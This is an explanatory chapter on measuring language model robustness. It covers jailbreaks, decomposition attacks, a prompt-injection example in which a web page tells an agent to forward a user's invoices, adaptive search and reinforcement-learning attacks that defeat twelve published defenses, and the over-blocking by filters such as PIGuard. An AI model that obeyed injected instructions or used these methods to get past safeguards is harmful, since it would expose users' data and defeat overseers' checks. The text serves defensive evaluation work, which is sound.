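Without an agreed limit on attacks, it is unclear which successes should count. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless in a test of an image classifier because anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong. For the same reasons, defenses lack a precise goal. Mądry and colleagues derived adversarial training from such a goal, but designers of language model defenses can't do the same. Companies update their models without notice, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Testers must also check that a defended model is still useful.

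Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to the real one, and real problems are messier. The move answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers, but it doesn't make progress easier to measure. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones, which matter most when a single success could do great harm.

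A third objection is that stopping jailbreaks may be simpler than defending image classifiers. The right label for an image depends on the image, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore focus on the answer and ignore variations in the prompt.

A rule against harmful content is simpler to state, but it is easy to enforce only if a program can recognize that content. A company could reliably stop a model from printing a particular password in plain form, because software can search for those characters, but no such search covers every way of explaining how to build a bomb. Some researchers look instead for patterns in a model's activations that precede forbidden answers. Rando and colleagues reply that detectors of adversarial images also seemed promising until attackers adapted to them.

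They still see value in work on language models, because showing that a product can be made to do serious harm is useful even without a precise definition of harm. For scientific progress, they recommend studying smaller problems with exact rules, like the perturbation limit in earlier work on images. They mention, for example, letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length.

### Harm spread over harmless answers

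The rule "never produce this" also works only if the harm is contained in a single answer. Decomposition attacks get around it by splitting a harmful request into harmless questions, as Rando and colleagues note, citing a 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues.

A judge that checks each answer separately can miss harmful content spread across several answers. Suppose a model must not reveal a four-digit door code, and the judge flags any answer that contains the whole code. If someone asks for one digit at a time, each answer passes and the judge records no successes, but the number of possible codes falls from 10,000 to 1,000, then 100, 10 and one.

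A stricter judge could flag any answer that gives away even a single digit. For a dangerous subject, that would mean blocking every fact that might contribute to harm, including much of ordinary chemistry and biology. A judge could instead add up what a user has learned over a whole conversation, but it would also need to account for what the user already knew and what they had obtained from other accounts, other models or a library. Attacks on image classifiers don't raise this problem, because one wrong label is a complete success for the attacker.

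### Actions that software can check

Prompt injection is often easier to judge because the attacker usually wants the agent to take an action. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a web page telling an agent to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. After the run, a program can search the sent messages for that address. If it is there, the attack succeeded, and the tester doesn't need a judge to interpret the agent's words. Rando and colleagues cite AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks used to test CaMeL, as a setting where testers can precisely measure both the attack's success and the agent's usefulness.

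This restores the exact check that image researchers had, but it doesn't restore their limit on the attacker, who can still write anything in the web page. The check also requires the tester to fix the user's request in advance. Forwarding an invoice is a violation only if the user didn't ask for it, and in ordinary use the software may have no reliable record of what the user wanted.

Building such tests takes work because someone has to simulate the email account, bank or calendar and write a check for every task. For simplicity, many studies simulate the tools but let a language model judge the outcome, which brings back the errors that an exact check avoids. Even a well-built test covers only the actions its designer thought to look for. For example, a check of sent messages will miss injected text that makes an agent write a slanted summary.

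## Testing language model defenses against attackers who adapt

Even an exact check for success gives misleading results if the attacks are weak. Many designers of language model defenses have tested them on a fixed set of known attacks, or with a general attack algorithm that they didn't adapt to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations re-evaluated twelve published language model defenses, much as earlier teams had done for image classifiers in 2018 and 2020. They got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

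### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses belong to four families:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, and RPO adds text that an optimizer chose to prevent harmful answers.
- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
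- Four are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats a failure as a sign of hidden instructions. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that the outside content caused them.

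All the attackers worked in a loop. They proposed a text, scored the result, selected the most promising attempts and used them to write the next ones. The loop took four forms:

- The gradient attack was GCG, which the researchers used only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training made five attempts per session and saw a response and a score after each. Training then adjusted its weights by comparing 32 such sessions.
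- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no wouldn't show whether an attempt had come closer.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defense. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks that CaMeL's designers also used. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last row, where it ran on Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. Meta-SecAlign's designers reported the 2% in that row, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the standard text.

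| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% | 73% |

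The researchers tested the other four defenses on different tasks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time while making the protected model do a different task from the one the user had set.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent solved only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defense. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may therefore come from blocking too much.

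A static test also can't show whether a defense helps if its attack never works on the undefended model. This happened with another model, GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack always failed, but the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits most of their results but not this drop. They expect a larger budget would also raise success against GPT-5 Mini.

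The twelve defenses don't represent every approach. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL because their agents plan their actions before reading the injected text, so the attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks.

### What the attackers had that a customer lacks

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. They tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They defend this as normal practice in computer security, where a system doesn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. But a company that runs a filter still needs to know how much work an attack takes, because many attackers will give up or get caught.

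Some attacks also used information that an outsider wouldn't have. The search against the filters used each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that described the defense, and its scores depended partly on the target model's probabilities. Against Data Sentinel, the score also used the probability that the detector would repeat its secret key. The study also doesn't model account bans.

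Two results suggest that most of the defenses would have failed even against attackers with less access. On Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with full information, so keeping the design secret helped only a little. The people in the competition didn't know which defense, if any, they faced, yet together they beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios on which the search succeeded only 69% of the time. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which someone who plants instructions in a stranger's email can't do.

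Defenses described as "broken" can also differ greatly in how much effort they take to beat. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON, so a success against MELON took nearly thirty times as many submissions. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 28.8% without a defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. The competition rewarded the shortest successful text, so people had a reason to keep submitting after finding one that worked, which could raise the success rate. Rates per submission are therefore only a rough guide to effort.

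### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured cost directly in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tested these attacks on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per area first, then on 24 others if it worked on at least half, and finally on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

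| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The prices also depend heavily on expertise. About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks.

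The two zeros are weaker evidence than the two failures. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, as many as 0.3% of all attacks could still work, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had already beaten filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The leaderboard is therefore a large static test, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

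The judge probably undercounted successful attacks. On 600 answers labeled by humans, it flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If these error rates held for every attack, the judge would report a 75% success rate for an attack that worked on about 98% of requests. The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for these errors to change the ranking.

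A count of universal jailbreaks also gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

Other testers measure how many hours or attempts a successful attack takes. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI broke every system it tested, but that for some models the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted, so a newer model isn't automatically harder to break. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3, the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found no longer worked, but there were as many jailbreaks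 or more in each of the other areas.

According to November 2026 figures from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attempt at a jailbreak for chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Repeated attempts usually aren't independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, but a low success rate for one attempt is still weak evidence of how well a model resists a persistent attacker.

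### Success over repeated attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the machine learning conference ICML, measures how attackers' success grows over repeated attempts. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a model, the defender, a job such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to customers, and lets an attacker write part of the input. Software then checks the defender's output for something forbidden, such as a password. The attacker is another language model. It has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier responses, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

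Three models played both roles, in 945 contests:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers, first round only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| All attackers, within 15 rounds | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 attacks | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 attacks | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro attacks | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the 15-round figures are not a ceiling. (The conference abstract by Jain, Hartmann and Li gives slightly higher ones, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

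The rise alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with a 1% chance of success per round would succeed at least once in 15 independent rounds 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. To separate learning from luck, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran a test on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same number of attempts but no memory of them won none.

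Memory helped defenders too. In another test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started fresh each round and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the conversation. An attacker can avoid this defense by opening a new session, unless the service links the sessions.

The choice of attacker mattered as much as the choice of defender. A company that tested Claude Opus 4.6 with only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would report an attack success rate of 2.9%, a fifth of the rate when Opus attacked itself. Models sometimes refuse to attack, which may explain part of the difference. Using all three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as using the best one alone, though it took three times as many contests.

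Jain, Hartmann and Li also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests in the benchmark. The inputs worked 67% of the time against the original model and 12% of the time against the other two models. A static test set made from attacks on one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. Since a third of the replays failed even on the original model, a single failed attempt doesn't show that an attack has stopped working.

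Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that the averages did not show. Opus gave away a secret from an earlier session in 9 of 15 contests, while each of the other two models did so once. Gemini accepted a false claim of authority in 8 of 15, and the others never did. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both differences, but most of the scenarios had only five contests per pair of models, too few for a detailed ranking.

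### Checks that fail for text

For image classifiers, testers can often tell from the results alone that an attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that one of the 2019 checks, that an attack without limits always succeeds, doesn't carry over to language models, since even unrestricted attacks have needed considerable manual effort to break them. Some of the other checks also lose much of their value:

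| Check for images | Problem with text | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| An attack without limits always succeeds | No prompt is certain to work, and a search can miss the ones that do | Build a test model that a known input is certain to unlock |
| The attack succeeds on the undefended model | Automated attacks often fail there too | Report success with and without the defense side by side |
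| A white-box attack beats a black-box one | Gradient attacks on text are weak, so they can lose even if the defense hides nothing | Run several kinds of attack and count a request as broken if any succeeds |
| Further steps hardly change the result | Success may still be rising when the budget runs out | Report success at every budget, not only the last |

Schwinn and colleagues suggest the first replacement, which is to train a model to withhold a harmless secret, such as a key, unless the prompt contains a particular hidden text. A successful input then certainly exists, so an attack that doesn't find one has failed.

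Such a test can be too hard to be useful. If the hidden text were five random words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities. A black-box attacker who gets no sign of being close would never find it, however good the search. We could not infer from that failure how the same search would do against a real defense, where partial success helps guide the next attempt. The test therefore needs a secret that the model reveals gradually, or an attacker who can see the model's probabilities.

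Schwinn and colleagues also recommend narrower tasks, because a program can detect whether a model used a forbidden slur far more reliably than a judge can decide whether an answer is harmful. To make results repeatable, they want researchers to concentrate on open-weight models and shared leaderboards, and companies to keep fixed versions of their models available for research.

A serious objection to testing on simple tasks is that they leave out much of what protects a real product, including filters and user monitoring. People have also found weaknesses in leading models that automated attacks missed, some of them through simple rewording. Simple tasks are therefore better for testing whether an attack algorithm works than whether a product is safe.

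One of their predictions has already proved wrong. They expected the cost of attacking language models to discourage independent researchers from re-testing defenses the way they had for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses that same year, though with the resources of several leading companies.

### How to judge a claim of robustness

Suppose a company announces that its new safety filter stops 99% of jailbreaks. It tested the filter with 500 prompts from a public collection, and a judge considered five of the answers harmful. The company and the numbers in this example are invented, but the steps below apply to any such claim.

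1. Find out what the attacker could see. The company sent each prompt once and made no use of the reply, whereas a customer sees a block notice and can try again. An independent tester therefore gives the attacker the notices and a description of the filter, but not its scores.
2. Check whether the attack adapted to the defense. The 500 prompts are older than the filter, and its designers may have trained it on them. The tester instead runs a search that revises its prompts after every reply, using 50 harmful requests.
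3. Plot success against the budget. The judge reports a success on 1 request after one attempt, 5 after ten attempts, 14 after 100 and 20 after 200. The curve is still rising, so a larger budget would probably raise the rate above 40%.
4. Count the flagged queries. A successful request took a median of 80 attempts, and the filter blocked 60 of them. At two cents per attempt, the fees come to $1.60. But if the company suspends an account after ten blocks, the attacker also uses up six accounts, which probably cost more than the queries.
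5. Let people try. Thirty experienced red-teamers spend ten hours each and find two universal jailbreaks, or one per 150 hours. The company should publish the hours along with the result, because finding nothing in ten hours would mean little.
6. Validate the judge. People read the 20 answers it flagged and confirm 14. They also read the answers to the other 30 requests and find three harmful ones that the judge missed. This makes 17 of 50, or 34%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 48%. The search stopped too early on the six false alarms, so the tester should resume it there.
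7. Measure false refusals with the same settings. The filter blocks 0.3% of ordinary requests and 12% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Without these figures, a filter that blocked everything would look perfect. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.
8. Repeat the tests after every update. The company replaces the underlying model, and only 2 of the 17 successful prompts still work. But when the tester runs the search again, it succeeds on 16 requests. The update stopped particular prompts and left the weakness in place.

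The company could still say that its filter stops 99% of a collection of known jailbreaks. It would have to add that an attacker who knows the design and can replace about six accounts per answer gets past the filter on roughly a third of harmful requests within 200 attempts.
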